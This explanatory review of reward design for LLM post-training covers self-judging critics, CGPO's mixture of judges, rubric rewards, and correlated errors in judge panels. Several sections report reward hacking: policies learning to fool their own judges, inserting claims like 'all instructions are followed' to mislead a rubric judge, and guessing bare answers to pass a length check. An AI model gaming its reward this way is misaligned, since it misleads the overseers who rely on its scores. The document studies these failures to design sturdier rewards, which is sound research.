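- Core rubrics describe the assistant that Moonshot wants. They ask for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive rubrics block known tricks. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer.
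- For particular kinds of instruction, Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics by hand.

The second kind shows that Moonshot was worried about praise, because a model can sway a judge by praising the question or its own answer without making the answer any better.

Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 to act as a critic, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to problems that have a checkable result. Moonshot doesn't describe this update in detail. In the simplest version, the critic would be trained to prefer a program that passes its tests over one that fails.

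The updates should keep the critic from falling behind as the policy changes, as a frozen judge would. They also connect the critic to ground truth, which Yuan and colleagues' original loop lacked. But Moonshot needs the benefit to transfer, and a critic that gets better at spotting a broken program may not get better at spotting a dull story. Yang and colleagues found that LaSeR's verdicts were less reliable outside mathematics, which is a reason for doubt.

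Checkable problems also cannot correct a fault in the rubrics. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single definite answer. A critic that applied these rules perfectly would still teach the model to be overconfident.

Self-criticism was only one of K2's rewards. A separately trained judge checked for factual claims that the context didn't support, and another check looked for false claims to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a length limit, which counteracts a judge's bias towards long answers.

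In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. That ranking reflects the whole model, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed. In describing the critic, Moonshot gives neither its accuracy nor a comparison with a model trained without it.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek has since extended self-judging beyond proofs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself, which reasons about an answer under a rubric and then scores it. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge and to answer together.

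Training the two together brings back the risk that the policy learns to approve of everything. Human-annotated verdicts would prevent that, and DeepSeek used some, which it describes as a minimal but diverse set. In its description, DeepSeek doesn't say how many it used or how it rewards a verdict. It promises "highly robust scoring" but doesn't report the judge's accuracy or compare the judge with the older kind of reward model.

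The self-judge also influenced the released models only indirectly. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialists for different fields, then trained each final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. A bias in a specialist's judging could pass to the final model, but the final model's benchmark scores are weak evidence about the judge.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses self-verification more safely in formal mathematics. In the more compute-intensive of two test procedures, the system writes proofs in ordinary language, filters them by self-verification and gives the remaining ones to an agent that writes a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A strict checker then decides whether the formal proof is accepted. An error in self-verification can waste computing time or discard a good idea, but it can't get a false proof accepted.

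Moonshot's newer abstracts give less detail. The one for *Kimi K2.5* (2026) focuses on joint training with text and images and on running several agents in parallel. The one for *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but not who or what judges the general ones. Abstracts seldom include such detail, so its absence doesn't suggest that Moonshot has dropped the self-critic.

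### RLSR: one judge, four prompts

Small experiments can isolate factors that these large projects combine. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR). A frozen copy of the model sees the question and the policy's final answer, but not its reasoning, and replies "correct" or "incorrect". GRPO trains the policy on that verdict.

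Their first task was Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A solution takes some search to find but only arithmetic to check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, each time with a different judging prompt, and used a program to measure how often the judge was wrong.

Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four prompts. The policy then learned to fool it under three of them, and the judge's reward stopped matching true accuracy. With the most explicit prompt, this did not happen, and accuracy rose by about 20%, the same as in a run that used the program as the reward. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with their planted flaw.

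On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.8. The policy kept improving, although the false-positive rate rose slowly. Some of those false positives were probably right answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

The researchers then had Qwen2.5-7B generate practice problems, solve them and judge its own solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee. The paper reports this as an 8% improvement over the original model and as better than GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so the one-point lead over GPT-4o amounts to a fifth of a problem. The 9,000 practice problems were also variants made to resemble the exam's questions, so the score doesn't show how well the model integrates in general.

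In the last experiment, GPT-4o judged a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model. The Qwen model's score rose from 50% to 67%, though GPT-4o itself could solve only 42% of the exam. A judge can apparently be useful even if it is worse at solving the problems, which supports the idea that checking an integral is easier than finding one. GPT-4o was also harder to fool and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. The higher score isn't self-improvement, though, because the judge was an external model.

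### Countdown again, against an entropy reward

He and colleagues found in their comparison that rewards based on votes or confidence eventually stop improving the model. They used Countdown to test whether rewards based on the model's own verdicts would do better. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems and tested them on 1,000 others. One run used the model's verdict on its own answer as the reward, a second rewarded a high average log-probability (which they class as an entropy reward), and a third rewarded answers that a scoring program accepted.

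For both models, self-verification raised accuracy clearly more than the entropy reward did. Around step 200 the verdicts agreed less often with the scoring program, which the researchers interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising.

The model's verdict alone most likely set the reward in the self-verification run. The scoring program set it in the third run and measured accuracy in all three. The paper is unclear about this because it says the researchers used the program "for reward score computation" just before listing all three runs, which could mean that even the self-verification run took its reward from ground truth. But if the program had set the reward in that run, the two would always have agreed, and there could have been no dip at step 200. The paper also calls the model's verdict the "proxy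 reward used during training".

The recovery in agreement between the judge and the program is weaker evidence against reward hacking than the researchers suggest. If the policy were right 60% of the time, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the program 60% of the time, and that agreement would rise as the policy improved. The steady rise in true accuracy is stronger evidence against reward hacking.

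He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards stay reliable however sophisticated the model's answers become. This is true of a program that does arithmetic, but the judge in their experiment was a language model following a prompt, and its reliability changed during training.

Whether the training worked also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried one adapted from RLSR and a stricter one that told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject at once anything that wasn't a valid expression. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only with the stricter prompt. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started above 60%, higher than the base model ever got, and passed 80% with either prompt. The researchers conclude that the ability to follow instructions is the key to self-verification. But instruction tuning and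 the choice of prompt are both sources of outside information. In both Countdown studies, the researchers needed a program that checked answers against the rules to find out which prompts had failed.

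## Constrained Generative Policy Optimization: several judges, one for each kind of fault

Moonshot supplemented Kimi K2's critic with separate checks for particular faults. Researchers at Meta had already built a training method around such checks. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) called the checks a mixture of judges and the method Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). Each judge looks for one kind of fault, and an answer that fails any judge's check receives no reward.

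### How one blended reward goes wrong

A general assistant has to chat, follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Developers often train a reward model for each goal and add up the scores with fixed weights. Xu and colleagues object that the same weights can't suit every prompt, since weights of 90% for helpfulness and 10% for harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They also object that each reward model has its own flaws for the policy to exploit, so stopping training in time to prevent this on one task may be too early or too late for another.

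In one example from the CGPO paper, the model has to simplify 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36). The reward model gave 4.75 points to a solution that lost the minus sign and answered 15, and only 4.59 to one that correctly answered −15. Checking the answers against the answer key would have caught the error.

People can miss such faults too. In another example, the researchers labelled a program meant to recognise perfect cubes as high quality, but it takes a square root instead of a cube root, so it rejects 27. A unit test would have caught this error.

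### From prompt to update

CGPO has five steps.

1. Developers sort the prompts into tasks. The paper uses general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, engagement (giving answers that users like) and harmful requests.
2. The policy samples answers to each prompt.
3. The judges chosen for that task check every answer. An answer is acceptable only if it passes all of them.
4. The task's reward model scores the answers.
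5. An optimiser computes an update for each task, and the algorithm adds the updates together using preset weights.

Each task also has its own training settings. Mathematics, code and instruction following have precise judges, so the policy samples more answers per prompt and is allowed to move further from the starting model. Chat has less precise judges, so its limits are tighter.

Raw reward-model scores are hard to compare across prompts, because preference training determines only relative quality. CGPO therefore compares each answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt, which comes from the training data or from the starting model. If every judge accepts the answer, its reward is

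σ(r(answer) − r(baseline))

and otherwise its reward is 0. The formula estimates the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the baseline.

Suppose the baseline in the arithmetic example scores 4.00.

| Answer | Raw score | Calibrated reward | Reward after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 4.75 | 0.68 | 0 |
| −15 (right) | 4.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If these were the only two answers in the batch, subtracting their average reward from each would, without a judge, leave the wrong answer with +0.02 and the right one with −0.02. With the judge, the wrong answer would get −0.32 and the right one +0.32.

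The reward model's score still matters after the judge accepts an answer. If that score is five points below the baseline, a correct answer gets a reward of only 0.007, barely more than a wrong one, so training can discourage correct solutions that the reward model scores low.

The paper describes three optimisers. CRPG is a policy-gradient method that uses the rewards above to make good answers more probable and bad ones less so. It also shrinks an answer's reward as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the starting model. An answer halfway to a set limit keeps half its reward, and one at the limit gets none. CODPO builds DPO pairs from the highest-scoring accepted answer and the lowest-scoring rejected one. CRRAFT fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring accepted answer, weighted by its calibrated reward.

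The researchers prove that, under assumptions they call mild, CRPG drives the share of rejected answers towards zero. The proof counts an answer as acceptable if the judges accept it, so it does not cover faults the judges miss.

### The judges

| Judge | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer with an answer key |
| Code | Runs the program on unit tests |
| Instructions | Applies rules for more than 30 kinds of request, such as "answer in two paragraphs" |
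| False refusal | A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 detects refusals of harmless requests |
| Factuality | Llama 3 70B compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Safety | LlamaGuard2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, applies written guidelines |

The last three are LLM judges. To avoid randomness, the researchers compare the probabilities each judge gives to the words for "pass" and "fail" and take the more probable word as the verdict, instead of having the judge write one.

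The factuality judge runs only on trivia and science questions with known answers. It checks whether a response matches the known answer, allowing for different wording.

The mathematics and code judges reject some correct answers because they can't find the final answer or the program in the text. Xu and colleagues accept these false rejections because the rejections teach the policy to follow the requested format. That choice affects the results on coding tests.

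### Results on Llama 3 70B

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 70B on demonstrations, trained it for 3,000 steps with DPO as a warm-up, and then ran each method for 600 steps. They compared CGPO with PPO, which used no judges and a single reward model trained on all the preference data. HumanEval's zero-shot prompt contains only the programming problem, while its four-shot prompt puts four solved examples before it.

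| Measure | Warm-up model | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 13.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 75% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| MATH | 44% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Harmless requests refused | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
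| Safety violations | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The paper's table contains exceptions to its claim that CRPG and CRRAFT outperform PPO and DPO on all benchmarks. On MBPP, another programming test, CRRAFT scored 58% with four examples and PPO scored 62%. CRRAFT was far ahead in chat, and CRPG was usually best in mathematics and code.

After PPO, the model solved 0.6% of HumanEval problems zero-shot, but 66% when it saw four examples first. The examples show what form an answer should take, so PPO probably changed how the model presented its code much more than how well it could program. CRPG's zero-shot rise from 15% to 76% also looks like mostly a change of format, because its four-shot score rose by only one point. The code judge probably taught the model to present programs in a form that a test can read.

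PPO and CRPG differed in their optimisers and reward models as well as in the judges. To isolate the effect of the judges, the researchers ran CRPG again without them and kept everything else the same. Zero-shot coding scores began to fall after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO, so the judges had prevented this decline in the original CRPG run. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-shot coding tests still rose without the judges, but by less than with them.

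This test removed all the judges at once. The judges most relevant to these benchmarks are the answer key and the unit tests, so the test compares a reward model alone with a reward model plus ground truth. The paper has no run that uses ground truth alone, as ordinary RLVR does, so we can't tell from the reasoning results whether a mixture is better than a single exact check.

### A trade-off between two judges

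Before the warm-up, the model refused 18% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights". CRPG cut this to 4%, but safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. CODPO had fewer violations but more false refusals than the warm-up model. Only CRRAFT improved on both measures.

Although the method handles each task separately to avoid such compromises, all the tasks update the same parameters, so learning to refuse less often in chat can make the model less cautious elsewhere. The safety scores may also miss some violations, because the researchers trained the policy against LlamaGuard2 and measured safety with a classifier similar to Llama Guard, and two similar models may overlook the same things.

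### What comes from outside

None of CGPO's reward comes from the policy's own verdicts, votes or confidence. It uses several external teachers instead:

- **Human preferences.** The reward models learned from public collections of comparisons and from about 244,000 human-annotated safety comparisons. The engagement reward drew on about a million likes and dislikes from chatbot users.
- **Answer keys and tests.** The training prompts included about 112,000 mathematics problems with known answers and 7,070 programming problems with unit tests.
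- **Other models.** Llama 3 70B judged facts and wrote the instruction-following prompts, while two smaller models judged safety and refusals.

The method therefore doesn't remove the teacher. It gives each one a narrower question.

### Why every judge has to accept

Suppose five judges each look for a different fault. Each catches its fault 80% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of answers without it, and the judges' errors are independent. The table shows the chance that an answer is accepted under three rules.

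| Answer | Only the judge for fault A | All five must accept | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Fault A | 20% | 16% | 99% |
| Fault B | 95% | 16% | 99% |
| Faults A and B | 20% | 3% | 91% |

A majority vote fails here because four of the five judges don't check for fault A. A solution that is polite, safe, complete and well formatted but has the wrong answer wins four to one. Voting suits a panel, whose judges all answer the same question, because a single dissent is then more likely to be a mistake. If all five judges looked for the same fault with the error rates above, and their errors were independent, a majority would accept 99.9% of sound answers and only 6% of faulty ones.

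Requiring every judge to accept an answer catches more kinds of fault but also rejects more good answers. The judge for fault A has a J of 0.75 on that fault and zero on fault B. Together, the five judges have a J of 0.61 on every fault. Most of the drop from 0.75 comes from false rejections, which rise from 5% with one judge to 23% with five and 40% with ten. False rejections rise more slowly if the judges tend to reject the same answers, for example because of unusual formatting.

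Even perfect judges can give the policy little training signal. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) writes this kind of reward as a product of zeros and ones and notes that it becomes exponentially sparse. If a policy meets each of ten requirements 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. About 40% of groups of eight rollouts would then contain no accepted answer and give GRPO no training signal.

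### Full marks or partial credit

Partial credit would let the policy learn from those groups. In an example from *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a response must have a fixed number of bullet points, mention a certain city and avoid a certain word. A response that meets two of these three requirements gets 2/3 instead of zero. But the policy can then earn a good reward without ever completing the task.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Meta. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts that each came with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. A judge checked every criterion, and in the main version a response earned a reward of 1 if it met them all and 0 otherwise.

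| Reward | Prompts on which every criterion was met |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.4% |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6% |
| All or nothing | 58.1% |

An equal mix of the all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards scored 55.7% according to the paper, but the three category scores printed beside that figure average 52.8%. The all-or-nothing reward scored highest whichever figure is right, but it had an advantage because the benchmark also counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. The partial-credit reward did better in one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, where it scored 64.4% and the all-or-nothing reward scored 56.4%.

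The judge relied on a lot of human work. Llama 4 Maverick had an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts when it was only prompted to judge, and 0.728 after it was trained on experts' verdicts. Experts also wrote thousands of rubrics to train the model that generated the other rubrics.

In early runs, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers responded by adding checks for specific faults, as in CGPO. Every rubric gained two criteria, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against unfinished responses. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with example responses rather than a measured rate.

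Other designs allow partial credit but differ in how they treat serious faults. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives weighted credit for each criterion met, but a confirmed serious error cancels credit for both the rubric and the final answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses first by how many hard rules they satisfy, then uses softer criteria to break ties. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) average a rubric score, an overall score from a language model and the share of program checks passed, so a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another. Training on this average raised Qwen3-4B's mean score on five instruction-following and writing benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1.

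### When requiring everything teaches a model to guess

Adding a reasonable requirement can ruin training even if every check is exact. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with two checks. One compared the final answer with the key, and the other tested whether the response was shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is again measured by pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four answers is right.

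| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | 479 | 0.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1 only if right and short | 14.2% | 9 | 12.5% |
| Half for right, full if also short | 45.3% | 220 | 16.4% |

Every rewarded response in the third row was both right and short. But the untrained model almost never reasoned its way to a right answer in so few tokens. Guessing was an easier way to pass both checks, so the policy learned to output a bare answer of about nine tokens. One guess in eight was right, which earned more reward than the policy trained only for correctness would have earned under the same rule.

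In the last row, every correct answer gets a reward, with a bonus for brevity, and a wrong answer gets nothing however short it is. This kept most of the accuracy and cut the length by a third.

Giving brevity less weight did not work for this model. With 90% of the weight on correctness and 10% on brevity, pass@4 was 20.2%. When all the answers in a group are wrong, only the short ones get any reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a reward of 0.1 for brevity produces as large an advantage as a reward of 1 would.

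CGPO already has a gate of this kind, because its judges decide whether an answer earns any reward and the reward model decides how much. Li and colleagues did not test CGPO, but their result suggests that correctness belongs in the gate, while a preference that the policy can rarely satisfy honestly is safer as a bonus.

### Matching the judge to the fault

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialised judges are worth using. They sorted the constraints in each instruction into hard ones, such as length or a required keyword, and soft ones, such as style. A program checked the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checked the soft ones. Each check scored 1 if the response met all the constraints of its kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

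The supervised version of *Tulu 3* was trained with different combinations of checks. IFEval tests only instructions that a program can check, while CFBench covers a wider range of instructions.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4% | 63% |
| Program for hard constraints, QwQ for soft ones | 84.5% | 72% |
| QwQ for both | 81.7% | 70% |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
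| Program for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |

In the last row, a policy rewarded only for meeting hard constraints scored lower on CFBench than it had before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward left most of them unchecked. Having some judge for each kind of fault mattered more than having specialised judges. Dividing the work between two specialised judges scored only two or three points higher than giving it all to QwQ.

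*Agent World Model* (2026) found a similar benefit in training agents that use software tools. Program checks alone sometimes rejected successful work because the simulated environment had flaws. The best results came from using a language model as the judge and giving it the program's findings.

### Checking the steps of a mathematical solution

Grading by an answer key gives every step of a solution the same reward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a step's correctness differs from that of the final answer. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had each step judged separately. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% were right.

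SRaR combines three checks: an answer key, a format rule and a rubric for each problem. To write a rubric, GPT-5 solves the problem several times, its solutions are checked against the answer key, and GPT-5 lists how the right ones differ from the wrong ones. The rubric has items for sound steps, known errors and unusually good ideas. During training, an LLM judge decides whether each item applies and to which step.

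The algorithm then computes two advantages. The first is GRPO's usual advantage, computed from a reward that is 90% for the right answer and 10% for the format. The second compares each step's rubric score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. Every token receives the sum of the two advantages.

Suppose three of eight well-formatted solutions are right, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If a wrong solution has one of only three good second steps among the eight, the rubric adds +1.29 to that step, for a total of +0.52. Training then makes the good step more likely and makes steps in the same solution that get no rubric credit less likely.

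Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, SRaR was more accurate than an earlier method that gives the whole solution one rubric score, by 3.57 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points on Qwen3-32B. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The earlier method also taught the model to keep rewriting and rechecking its work, because visible effort raised the rubric score. This happened in 48.1% of its solutions, compared with 26.5% of SRaR's.

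The paper's claim that under SRaR "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric" is too strong. Keeping the two advantages separate stops rubric scores from distorting the comparison with the answer key, but rubric scores still add to the total. If the judge mistakes a bad second step for a good one, that step gets the same +0.52. CGPO would have given the whole solution zero. SRaR gives up that protection to learn from the good parts of failed solutions, so the accuracy of its LLM judge matters more.

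### A policy that writes its own criteria

These methods all take their criteria from outside the policy. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), by Yu, Xu and colleagues, the policy writes a rubric for each prompt and then an answer meant to satisfy it. A separate judge checks the answer against this rubric and against one supplied with the training data. The reward is

0.3 × (score on supplied rubric) + 0.5 × (score on own rubric) + 0.2 × (format score)

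A policy that writes its own grading rubric can raise its score by writing an easy one. The format score is highest for a rubric with ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This prevents a rubric with a single trivial criterion, but ten trivial criteria would still earn the full format score. The supplied rubric is a better safeguard because the policy can't raise its score on that rubric by writing an easy one of its own.

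With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method averaged 3.87 points higher on three instruction-following benchmarks than training on the supplied rubrics alone. Yu and colleagues also report that training on only the policy's own rubrics worked at least as well as training on only the supplied ones. That version still relied on other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 5,000 demonstrations that taught the policy to write rubrics, and the judge learned from a larger Qwen3 model whose verdicts the researchers filtered using preference labels.

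## Panels of judges: how many independent votes they hold

Each judge in CGPO looks for a different fault. In a panel, several judges answer the same question, and their scores are averaged or their votes counted in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In the earlier five-judge example, a majority vote accepted only 6% of faulty answers, on the assumption that the judges erred independently. Researchers who measured the errors of real judges found that even large panels held only about two independent votes.

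The hope that a panel will be more accurate than a single judge rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors err independently, the majority vote is right more often as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25.

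*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards the judges' own outputs.

### Counting effective votes

To check whether judges err independently, researchers list which items each judge got wrong and calculate the correlation between the lists. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and err independently, both are wrong on 9% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both are wrong on about 18% (0.09 + 0.44 × 0.21).

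For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's number of independent votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Nine judges with ρ = 0.44 have 9/4.52 = 1.99 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, or 2.27 in this case.

| Judges | Effective votes, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 |
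|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.3 |

### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.44 comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

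Kohli gave the judges 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

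| Test | ρ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests, and the panel won the fourth, MNLI, by only two items in a thousand. But Kohli needed the labels to identify the best judge. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a developer without labels wouldn't have known which to use. The single judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, and using the panel avoided the risk of choosing the least accurate one. Kohli reconciles these results with those of Verga and colleagues by noting that a panel can beat the average judge and still lose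 to the best.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because people also tend to make the same mistakes on difficult items. By the same formula, ten human labels per item amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations on these items were at least twice as high. Even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

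Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature hardly changed the number of independent votes, while asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies also made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

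Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. Kohli concludes that no weighting can overcome the correlation, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the experiment supports. One of the methods weighted each judge by its accuracy, which gives similarly accurate judges nearly equal weights. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. A developer with some labelled examples may therefore gain more by using them to choose a judge than by adding judges.

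### Thirty-two judges, measured in people

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. By Kohli's measure, the panel held 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes respectively, slightly fewer than the panel of nine.

Li, Yu and Li argue that the count also depends on what the panel is for. Marking each verdict right or wrong ignores how opinion was divided, which is sometimes what a developer wants to know. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a random sample of m people estimates that split with an expected squared error of e/m, where e is the error from asking one person. On MNLI, e was about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the 32 judges were worth 0.454/0.197, or about 2.3 people. They were worth about 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li, Yu and Li estimate that an unlimited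 number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people, respectively.

A different panel of 32 did worse at judging whether online comments were toxic. It held 1.7 effective votes and was worth 1.5 people.

Choosing judges well helped more than adding judges. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps replaced strong judges that mostly repeated each other's errors with judges ranked 15th to 32nd for accuracy. A measure of how varied the panel's errors were rose by 25–56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the small accuracy gain may be luck.

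### Do stronger models err more alike?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that more accurate models share more errors, which would make the problem worse as models improve. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Even after controlling for these factors, pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common.

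Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions simply by both being right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also rose with the models' capability.

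Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend, because strong models that find the true answer to a wrongly keyed question will appear to share an error. However, each result rests on more than one test, and a newer benchmark shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

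A judge's similarity to the model it grades also affects what it rewards. When Kim and colleagues graded models by their agreement with a judge's own answers, the judge overrated weaker models by accepting mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones by rejecting correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A policy trained on these grades would lose reward for answering such questions correctly.

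Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers and found that each gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The researchers also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the weaker models were less like them. A judge that differs from the policy may therefore be as useful as judges that differ from one another.

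### What optimisation does with a shared error

When a panel grades a fixed set of answers, the judges' shared errors affect only the answers that happen to trigger them. Training a policy on the panel's scores reinforces high-scoring answers, so the policy tends to learn to produce answers that all the judges overrate.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If three judges all overrate padded answers by one point, that point is shared error.

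| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Shared error | 0 | +1.0 |
| Each judge's own error | +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 |
| Scores | 7.3, 6.8, 6.9 | 7.3, 7.8, 7.4 |
| Average score | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Averaging the judges' scores completely removes their individual errors but not the error they share, so the padded answer wins even though it is worse. The judges disagree no more about the padded answer than about the short one, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the shared error.

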